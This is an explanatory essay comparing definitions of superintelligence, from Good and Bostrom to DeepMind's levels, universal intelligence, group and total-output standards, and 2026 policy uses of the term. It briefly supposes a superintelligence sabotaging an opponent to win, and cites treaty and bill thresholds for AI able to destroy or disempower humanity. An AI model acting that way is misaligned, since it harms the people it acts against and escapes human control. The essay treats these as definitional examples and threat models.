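# Defining superintelligence as outperforming all of humanity, and how copying, speed and parallel running affect the definition

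## What superintelligence has meant since 1965

Superintelligence is an intellect, usually a computer system, that exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who use the word mostly agree on that, but they disagree, often without noticing, about which humans the system has to exceed: the best person at each task, the best team anyone could assemble, or everyone alive at once. This matters for software because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of the same program, and a large group of ordinary workers can do work that no single genius could.

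### Basic terms

A cognitive task is one whose result depends on thinking and communicating, not on bodily strength or dexterity. Proving a theorem and negotiating a price are cognitive tasks, but laying bricks is not. Many jobs involve both cognitive and physical work. For example, a surgeon does cognitive work when reading a scan and deciding where to cut, but making the cut is mostly physical.

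Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Some authors take "a person" to mean a median adult and others an expert in each field, and a system could meet the first standard well before the second. Many people think of superintelligence as whatever comes after AGI, so their idea of superintelligence is vague too.

Most of the systems in this debate today are language models. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how an AI behaves. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. Training is slow and expensive, but the developer needs to do it only once for each version. When the model runs, the weights stay fixed and the computer calculates an output from a user's input. Inference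 compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is about 1,000 tokens. It normally produces them one at a time, each depending on the ones before.

An instance, or copy, is one running process of a model, with its own memory of its current task. Two people who put different questions to the same chatbot are using two instances, which share their weights but not their memories. A model's capability can therefore mean what one instance can do, or what all the instances running at once can do together. This ambiguity hardly arises with people, because there is only one of each person.

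### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The worry about superintelligence predates the term. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) traced the idea to a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a thinking machine might think "more intelligently than we do", and that even if people could switch it off, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing's "we" could mean each of us or all of us, though the distinction matters little in a warning.

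The statistician I. J. Good gave the first proper definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used the definition to argue that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. In a longer passage, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make.

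Good expected such a machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, according to the abstract in Virginia Tech's record of the paper, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory. He thought computers were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people were better at imagination. To pass his test, a machine would therefore have to surpass people in imagination as well.

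Good compared a machine with "any man". Read literally, this is quite demanding, because the machine must beat every person at everything they do with their mind, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. But the comparison is only with individuals, not with a laboratory, a company or a profession. Good also did not say how long the machine may take, or whether two such machines working together would count as one.

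Good's definition leaves out teams, which is a gap in his argument because people rarely design advanced machines alone. Three decades later the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked, in a note on the chip industry, that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new chip. A machine somewhat better than any one of those engineers might still do worse than all 400 together. Good could reply that a machine able to "far surpass" each engineer would also outperform the team, or that the owner of one such machine could build 400 of them. Either reply might be right, but each relies on an assumption that isn't in his definition.

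### Bostrom's two definitions

The most quoted definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. Bostrom first wrote the paper in 1997, and *Superintelligence*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, dates the definition to that year. Because the definition includes social skills, a machine that outclassed every physicist but could not hold a conversation would not qualify.

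The comparison is now explicitly with the best brains rather than any clever man, but the plural is ambiguous. It could mean the best brain in each field, so that the machine is compared with a different person each time, or a small group of people who are outstanding all round. The first reading is harder to satisfy and probably more natural.

Bostrom's definition is looser about the machine side. He said that it leaves open how the superintelligence is built, and his examples included "an ensemble of networked computers", so a whole network may be compared with individual human brains. Yet he wrote in the same paper that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. A network of machines would presumably have to function as a single intellect to qualify. He gave no rule for deciding when it does, and for thousands of instances of one model, each with its own memory,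 the answer is far from obvious.

Bostrom's forecast is also based on a single brain. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and he started by estimating how much computing one brain does. He assumed about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses (the connections between neurons), with each synapse carrying about 100 signals a second and each signal containing about 5 bits. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. An alternative estimate, which the roboticist Hans Moravec derived from the human retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹², less than either estimate, so Bostrom used the expected growth in computing power to date the arrival of sufficient hardware. His calculation doesn't cover how many such machines people would then build or what the machines could do together.

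Bostrom was already unsure how to treat speed. His *FAQ*, posted to a mailing list in August 1998, has nearly the same definition but distinguishes weak from strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain running faster, for instance a scan of someone's brain on a computer at a thousand times the biological rate. Strong superintelligence is better in kind as well as faster. He pointed out that speeding up a dog's brain would never produce the equivalent of a human one, but conceded that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut. It is also unclear whether weak superintelligence meets the main definition. A sped-up average person would get much more done than the best human brains in many fields, but would be "much smarter" than them only if smartness includes quickness. By the time of his 2014 book, Bostrom had replaced the pair with three forms, based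 on speed, numbers and quality.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) has a looser definition than the 1998 one, describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is now with "humans" rather than the best brains, and could mean typical people, top experts, or people working together with all their institutions. The definition also replaces "smarter than" with a comparison of performance. Observers can look for performance in results, so a system that got superb results through sheer speed or numbers has a better claim to be superintelligent under the 2014 wording than under the 1998 wording. The 2014 wording does not settle whether such a system should have to match one person's results or a whole industry's.

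At least one reviewer of the book, writing on the website Fourmilab, saw two milestones where the definition has one. The review describes systems more intelligent than any human who has ever lived, which may then advance rapidly to superiority over "all human society taken as a whole". The reviewer expected self-improvement to take a system from the first milestone to the second, a prediction that makes sense only if the two are different.

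### Three standards

Good's and Bostrom's definitions, and the many later variations on them, are easier to compare when they specify which human or group of humans a machine must outperform. Three versions cover most of what people mean.

- The best-human standard: the system beats, on each cognitive task, the person who is best at that task.
- The best-group standard: the system beats, on each task, the best result that any well-organised group of humans could reach.
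- The total-output standard: the system produces more cognitive work in a given time than all living humans together.

Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition fit the best-human standard fairly well, though both also require a large margin over the best humans. Bostrom's 2014 definition is compatible with any of the three standards.

Usage is still inconsistent in 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Guy Zidkia, head of the company mylo AI, who still uses the best-human wording, describing intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field". The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's figure has no clear meaning unless we know which humans he is comparing it with and what is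 being multiplied by a thousand.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

In September 2026 the word also acquired a much weaker official sense in the United States. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that official documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* objected the same day that the term already meant something entirely different. Trump then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" took 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

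A week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use the new name and the abbreviation SI in official communications. The order defines the name using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. That definition seems broad enough to include a spam filter. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), advised clients that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

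Agency documents show that the order renamed AI without setting a new threshold of capability. A system that counted as AI the day before counted as Super Intelligence the day after, with no change in what it could do. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice to applicants for medical research grants, reproduces the statutory definition of AI with "[Super]" in place of "Artificial". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops the government's voluntary AI standards, gave the title *Super intelligence* to its general AI page, which dates from 2017.

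That could still change, since the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Meanwhile, the old name is still in use. Giella found both names on the websites of several departments, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models that are close to, or have reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". He was using the older sense of the word, which applies to a system only if it is capable enough.

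Another proposal before American lawmakers, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does set a threshold, and it sets two. It would outlaw systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. Because a system only has to match humans, this threshold is closer to AGI than to anything Good or Bostrom described. The bill's summary does not specify which humans it means. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This second threshold compares the system with humanity as a whole, but a system might meet it without being better than people at most of what they do.

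## Better than the best human at every cognitive task

The best-human standard takes only a line to write down. Let T be the set of all cognitive tasks and s(x, t) the score that x gets on task t, where x can be a person or a machine and higher scores are better. An AI system A meets the standard if

for every task t in T: s(A, t) > the highest s(h, t) of any living person h

This definition leaves open which tasks belong in T, how far above the best person the system has to be, and whether it may take longer or spend more. Two people who both accept "better than the best human" can make these choices differently and so disagree about whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

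### A rival made of champions

Different people are usually best at different tasks. Suppose three people and an AI system take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Proving theorems | Negotiating | Translating poetry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 45 | 50 | 63 |
| Ben | 40 | 92 | 55 | 62 |
| Chloe | 50 | 60 | 97 | 69 |
| AI system | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Best human on each test | 95 | 92 | 97 | 95 |

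The system has a much better average than any of the three people, and it beats each of them on two of the three tests. Most employers would presumably hire it over any of them. But it fails the best-human standard on all three tests, because that standard compares it with the bottom row, which combines the best human score on each test. No single person matches that row. Each person works alone, so Ana never helps Chloe with a translation, and the row doesn't count what the three could do together.

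Some authors think of this composite as AGI. In his essay Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the AI-risk campaign nonprofit the Future of Life Institute, likens AGI to the ten most capable people the reader knows of, combined into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that can do what no human or group of humans could. A machine that barely met the best-human standard might therefore count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition but only as AGI under Aguirre's.

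The best-known published version of the standard is the top level of a scale from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that most people know by the rest of its title, "Levels of AGI", grade a system on generality (narrow or general) and on performance:

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
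- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than 100% of humans.

"Levels of AGI" calls a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence. The percentiles cover only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate people. If a million people play serious chess, a program at the 99th percentile must still pass 10,000 players to get from Level 4 to Level 5.

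### "Every" and "virtually all"

Taken literally, "every" means that a system that beats the best human on a million tasks but loses on one is not superintelligent. A high average doesn't help, because whether the system qualifies depends on the task where it does worst relative to the best human.

This is a serious obstacle because AI ability is so uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring it by taking a model's score on a task, subtracting the average human score, and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a 15-question American mathematics competition. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts the model (13.2 − 6.24) /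 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above average, or in roughly the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average, or in roughly the bottom 16%.

Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. A model that is above or below people by the same amount on every task gets 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1.50 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 0.91, mainly because the newer model's score on the puzzles rose to 75%. Two tasks are far too few to show that models in general are getting less jagged, and Morris and colleagues offered the numbers only to illustrate the method.

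The index can't show whether a model meets the best-human standard either. It compares models with average people (or average experts), and the worked example cuts off results at 3 standard deviations so that one very large strength doesn't outweigh everything else. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 is above that cutoff, and the best of eight billion people would be more than 6 standard deviations above average, well beyond the range of the chart.

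One well-known gap in AI ability opened and largely closed within 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March, puts an AI into small puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI tripled the score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history as it played. In September the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own software (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026,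 in *ARC Prize 2026*).

So at least part of the apparent lack of ability came from badly arranged memory. This makes the "A" in the formula ambiguous, since the same weights can pass or fail depending on the software around them. It seems fairest to test the whole system in its best available set-up, just as we would let a mathematician use paper.

Closing one gap doesn't show that there are no others. Mineault and Griffiths (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that jaggedness comes from what training data lacks. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behavior alone, so a model that learns from records of behavior picks them up poorly. If they are right, more of the same data may not fix some weak spots. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a superintelligence might be able to teach itself to overcome any weakness.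 A system could meet the standard and still be jagged, as long as it beat the best human at every task. It could be a thousand times better at one task and 1% better at another.

No test could confirm that a system is better than the best human at every cognitive task, because the list of tasks has no end. In their 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues point out that a tester can show a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached a level is much harder, so they suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. They don't set a pass mark, but expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, because individual people are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. That is a good reason for leniency about AGI, which is compared with one person, but a weaker one at Level 5, where the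 system is compared with the best person at each task and the standard therefore has no weak areas.

Most definitions of superintelligence say "virtually all" or "essentially all" instead of "every", presumably so that one trivial failure doesn't disqualify a system. Applying them means counting tasks, which have no natural units. Morris and colleagues mention psychological frameworks with about ten to twenty broad abilities and a European catalogue of about 14,000 professional skills. A 95% pass mark allows one failure on a list of 20 abilities and 700 on the list of skills. The one failed ability might be long-term planning, which would affect almost everything, while the 700 failed skills might all be minor. *Levels of AGI* avoids the count by using only two grades of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five.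 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. A list of faculties is easier to complete than a list of tasks, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, defends the strict wording well. It argues that "all tasks at expert level" is a coherent threshold, because a jagged system is one that hasn't reached it yet. This is a reply to some researchers who think that jaggedness makes AGI meaningless as a threshold. Jaggedness does make progress hard to measure, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to the goal or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

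The strict version is clear but possibly not very useful. A system that beats every scientist at science and every general at strategy would fail it if the best comedian still wrote better jokes, and very few people would care about that failure. Anyone who wants a practical threshold will probably accept "virtually all" tasks instead, along with arguments about how to count them.

### "Exceeds"

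Some students get all 15 AIME questions right, so a system with a perfect score can only tie with the best human. A tie fails the strict formula, which uses a "greater than" sign. Noughts and crosses has the same problem. Any careful adult can learn to play it perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so no machine can be better at it than the best human.

Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry written for the website Arbital, deals with this by grading performance on a five-step scale:

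- Optimal: nobody could possibly do better.
- Strongly superhuman: ahead of every human by a "significant margin".
- Weakly superhuman: usually ahead of every human, and always ahead of most of them.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Subhuman: worse than most humans.

On this scale, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Including "optimal" fixes the formula, since a system can now also pass a task by getting the highest possible score. Yudkowsky adds that this ceiling applies only to the game as its rules define it. In a real match, a superintelligence strongly motivated to win might sabotage its opponent.

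The weakly superhuman grade is useful for systems that beat the champion without dominating. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won its 1997 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at Level 4 of their scale and keep Level 5 for later programs such as Stockfish, so a single one-point win over the best human wasn't enough for Level 5.

Luck is another reason not to rely on single results. Suppose all eight billion people guess the outcomes of 30 fair coin tosses. About seven will get all 30 right, and no superintelligence could beat that score. The standard only makes sense if s(x, t) is an average over many attempts. Nobody beats 50% on that measure, so guessing coin tosses becomes another task with a ceiling.

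A rating scale could define a "significant margin" in chess, but most tasks have no such scale, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a novel to be 20% better than the best human novel. Yudkowsky has another test that doesn't need units. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but no person should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would already have taken into account whatever that person knows. Similarly, if someone spots a plan that seems to serve the system's goals better than its own plan, they have probably missed something. This test is more demanding than beating a champion's score, and for estimates Yudkowsky applies it to groups as well as individuals, which goes beyond the best-human standard.

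### "Cognitive"

Morris and colleagues take "cognitive" to mean non-physical. They think physical skills would make a system more general but shouldn't be required, though they accept that a machine might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks well. For jobs that mix the two, like surgery, a tester can try to assess the thinking separately from the manual skill. For instance, the tester could ask the system to plan an operation and have surgeons judge the plan, though this works less well when the thinking depends on touch.

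Private knowledge raises a stranger problem. Someone who saw a road accident can give testimony about it that no AI can, because the AI wasn't there. Giving testimony looks like a cognitive task, since it consists entirely of remembering and communicating. Similarly, each person is better than anyone else at describing their own childhood. If T includes tasks like these, no machine can ever meet the strict standard, however intelligent it is.

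A sensible fix is to count only tasks that a capable stranger could do given the same information. The stranger could analyze the witness's statement or write a biography from interviews, and so could a machine. This rule also excludes tasks that depend on who does them. A stranger can draft someone's apology or wedding vows but can't make them on that person's behalf, and can't cast that person's vote.

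This standard is hard to apply when people care who did the work. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to consist of tasks that people value, including for social and artistic reasons, and part of what people value in a sermon or a love song may be that a human meant it. If judges know which song came from a machine, they may rate it lower however good it is. Hiding the author makes the comparison fairer, but the judges can then assess only the words and music, and a listener could reasonably care about more than those.

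There are also tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Any success at a task where the best human scores zero counts as superhuman. This makes no difference if the definition requires a system to beat the best human at every task, but if it requires only "virtually all" tasks, including many such tasks could inflate the share that a system passes.

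### Time, money and tools

This definition does not account for time or cost. A system that needs a year and a million dollars to write a slightly better contract than the best lawyer writes in a day would still count as better than the lawyer at that task.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argued in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that resources don't belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This seems right about the word "intelligence", but it is less convincing for a threshold for superintelligence. Legg and Hutter also note that something with unlimited time might solve a hard problem with very little intelligence, just by trying a vast number of possible answers, so a fair comparison needs some time limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues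 set a stricter standard in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They expect a superintelligence to finish the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, though they compare it with large groups of human experts.

Tools raise a similar problem on the human side of the comparison. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may use them, and suggest that it should depend on the task. A self-driving car, for example, should probably be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers it would replace. But if people may use any tool, the standard changes whenever tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out the absurd result that humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it to do the task. They propose allowing the humans only the technology of 2010. The year is arbitrary, but some fixed date is necessary to keep the standard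 from rising as AI improves.

### A formula for "all tasks"

Most of these difficulties come from T, since nobody has a list of all tasks. In the same 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter tried to define the tasks mathematically instead of listing them. They started by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent keeps them if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think you can put nearly any game, problem or test into this form.

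The set of tasks is then E, every environment whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

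Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should favor the simple rule, and their weights give higher scores to agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

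No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no computer can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for the job requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A tester can still estimate Υ by trying an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test, which they said was not straightforward because the measure is only "asymptotically computable". This means a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value without anyone knowing how close it is. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to write the descriptions, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores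 higher.

Even an exact Υ score wouldn't show whether a system meets the best-human standard. That standard requires beating the best human at every task, but Υ is a weighted total, so strength in one environment can make up for failure in another. The weights are also odd from a human point of view. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that remembers which actions led to reward would score higher. Running a company is surely more complex than chess, so it would count for even less. Legg and Hutter also didn't know how well a human would score, and suspected that some learning algorithms might score higher, because much of the brain is specialized for processing the human senses. A machine could therefore overtake people on Υ while remaining worse at most of the things people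 do all day.

The formula does help at the upper end. The agent with the highest possible Υ, which Legg and Hutter call AIXI, is a rare example of a superintelligence defined without reference to humans. No one can build it, because it depends on the same uncomputable K. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, now use the score only as a loose guide to what greater intelligence means. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", but then someone has to decide what interests humans, which again means making a list.

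### A petition and a draft treaty

These choices matter more when people want to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it. The accompanying text describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Yudkowsky's definition, with a margin over the best human and some allowance for odd failures. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "all humans at most cognitive tasks". On a list of 14,000 skills, "most" could mean 7,001, so a system might meet the press release's definition long before it met the statement's.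 Both wordings are also ambiguous in the same way as Bostrom's 2014 definition, because "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone together.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper's introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". But the treaty's binding definition, in Article II, covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

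This definition needs no list of tasks, because only one task matters. It also suits the treaty's purpose of preventing extinction, for which it matters little whether a machine can write better than the best novelist. But no inspector can safely run the test, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can check. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computing to train. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

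Like the disempowerment clause in Sanders and Casar's bill, the treaty's definition could cover a system that is worse than people at many things. A system slightly better than the best person at everything would meet the best-human standard but might not meet the treaty's definition, because it would have to defeat armies, laboratories and governments, in which millions of people work together.

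## Better than any group of humans, or than all of humanity

A machine could outperform humanity in quality, by doing better work than any group of people could, or in quantity, by doing more work in a given time than everyone put together. People often confuse these two standards, although they matter for different reasons. A machine that could design better weapons than any national laboratory would be alarming even if it finished only one design a year. Billions of copies of a machine that did competent clerical work would threaten many jobs even if none of their work was brilliant.

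### Quality and quantity

The best-group standard changes one term in the formula for the best-human standard. Let g be any group of living people, and let s(g, t) be the best result the group could reach on task t if it organised itself well. A system A passes if

for every task t in T: s(A, t) > the highest s(g, t) of any group g

Because a group may have one member, the best group can't do worse than the best individual. Any system that passes the best-group standard therefore also passes the best-human standard. Requiring at least two members would make little difference, because a group can always leave the task to its best member. But a system can pass the best-human standard without passing the best-group standard. For example, a machine might design chips better than any engineer alive but worse than a team of 400.

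The size of the best group depends on the task. For designing a jet engine it may be thousands of people, but for writing a sonnet it is probably one.

For the total-output standard, let W(x) be the amount of cognitive work that x finishes in a year. The system passes if

W(A) > the sum of W(h) over every living person h

A system can do more work than all of humanity and still fail the best-human and best-group standards. Suppose 20 billion copies of a program, each about as good as a competent clerk, finish more work in a year than eight billion people do, but cannot, alone or together, write a novel as good as the best novelist's. Real copies may not be this limited. A system can also pass those two standards and fail to match humanity's total output. A single machine that answers any question better than any team could, but takes a week over each answer, would produce only 52 answers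 a year, while people finish billions of pieces of work every day.

The definition has to classify the slow machine as it is now, even if it might spend its first week designing a faster version of itself.

The best-group standard also depends on what counts as a task. If T includes "answer every email that anyone in the world receives today", the slow machine no longer meets the standard, because that task requires volume. It seems better to limit T to single problems and measure volume with the total-output standard.

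That standard also requires adding up different kinds of work, which is difficult. Suppose eight billion people each did one sum every ten seconds, without sleeping. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ sums a second would do as much arithmetic in one second as they would in 40 years. No one thinks this makes the supercomputer superintelligent, so arithmetic can't count for much in W. Measuring work by the human hours it would have taken treats a judge's hour and a telemarketer's hour as equal. Measuring it by what buyers pay is no better, because the price of any job is likely to collapse once machines can do it cheaply, and the machines' measured output would then fall as they did more work.

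### Companies and the scientific community

Some groups can already do things that no individual can, such as Boeing and Airbus designing airliners. But Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, he noted that you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

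The community could appoint a spokesperson, but the conversation would then be only as good as that person's. The best-group standard allows for this because a group of one counts. So to pass on conversation, a machine has to beat the best individual talker, even though committees are bad at conversation.

Slowness is a more general weakness of human groups. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, remarks that companies, governments and academic fields seem slow compared with the people in them. A company may need a month of meetings to reach a decision that any one of its managers could make in an afternoon.

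By 2014 Bostrom allowed that a group could be a superintelligence. His book describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects, whose performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of "any current cognitive system". Current systems presumably include today's companies and the scientific community, so those still don't qualify, but much better organised successors could.

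The conversation argument is also much weaker against a collection of AI instances. A user can talk to one instance of a model while a million others work on something else. Whether these instances form one intellect is as unclear as it was in 1998.

### Google DeepMind's team of experts

Genewein and colleagues avoid that problem by setting a higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*, posted in June 2026 and since revised. They allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They then require it to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated team could hypothetically achieve if it could recruit anyone alive, whether through its best individual or through an optimally sized group. This is very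 close to the best-group standard.

They also give a rough idea of the scale. A superintelligence should, at a minimum, reliably outperform:

- tens of thousands of well-coordinated people of expert level,
- who work for ten years on a single problem,
- with the technology and the accumulated culture, such as textbooks, of 2010.

It should also do the job about ten times faster. For a team of 30,000, this means beating 300,000 years of expert work within a year. With copying alone, this would take a great many human-level copies. Genewein and colleagues compare the team to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation.

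This bar is much higher than the best-human standard, but lower than "all of humanity" might suggest, because a few tens of thousands of people is a tiny fraction of eight billion. The difference probably doesn't matter for most single problems, since every subject has a limited number of experts and only a limited number of people can usefully work on the same problem.

They put AGI much lower, at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Between the two, they place a system that only matches human experts but does so in a broad range of fields. They think this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. No human is an expert in everything, so such a system would be unlike any person even if it never outperformed specialists in their own fields.

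The definition compares AI with what a group of humans could "hypothetically" achieve. AI has already surpassed what human researchers have achieved on some individual problems. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can "blow up" in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on questions of this kind for decades without settling them. But nobody had assembled tens of thousands of mathematicians, coordinated them well and kept them on that one problem for ten years, and such a team might have found the proof. Existing human results are therefore only a lower limit on what the best group could do, and a machine that beats all of them may still fall short of the definition.

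### Humans with better tools

People's abilities depend heavily on what earlier people left them. An ordinary engineering student can solve problems that nobody in 1500 could have solved, almost entirely because of textbooks, notation and computers. A standard that compares machines with humans therefore rises whenever humans get better tools.

Genewein and colleagues fix a starting date so that the team can't just build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Fixing the tools at the start isn't quite enough to prevent this, since the team could invent new ones in ten years. But Genewein and colleagues think ten years from 2010 would be too short to build a superintelligence and then solve the problem with it. AI researchers starting from 2010 technology had not built anything close to a superintelligence by 2020, but this evidence is suggestive at best, because they were not a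 coordinated team of tens of thousands pursuing that single goal.
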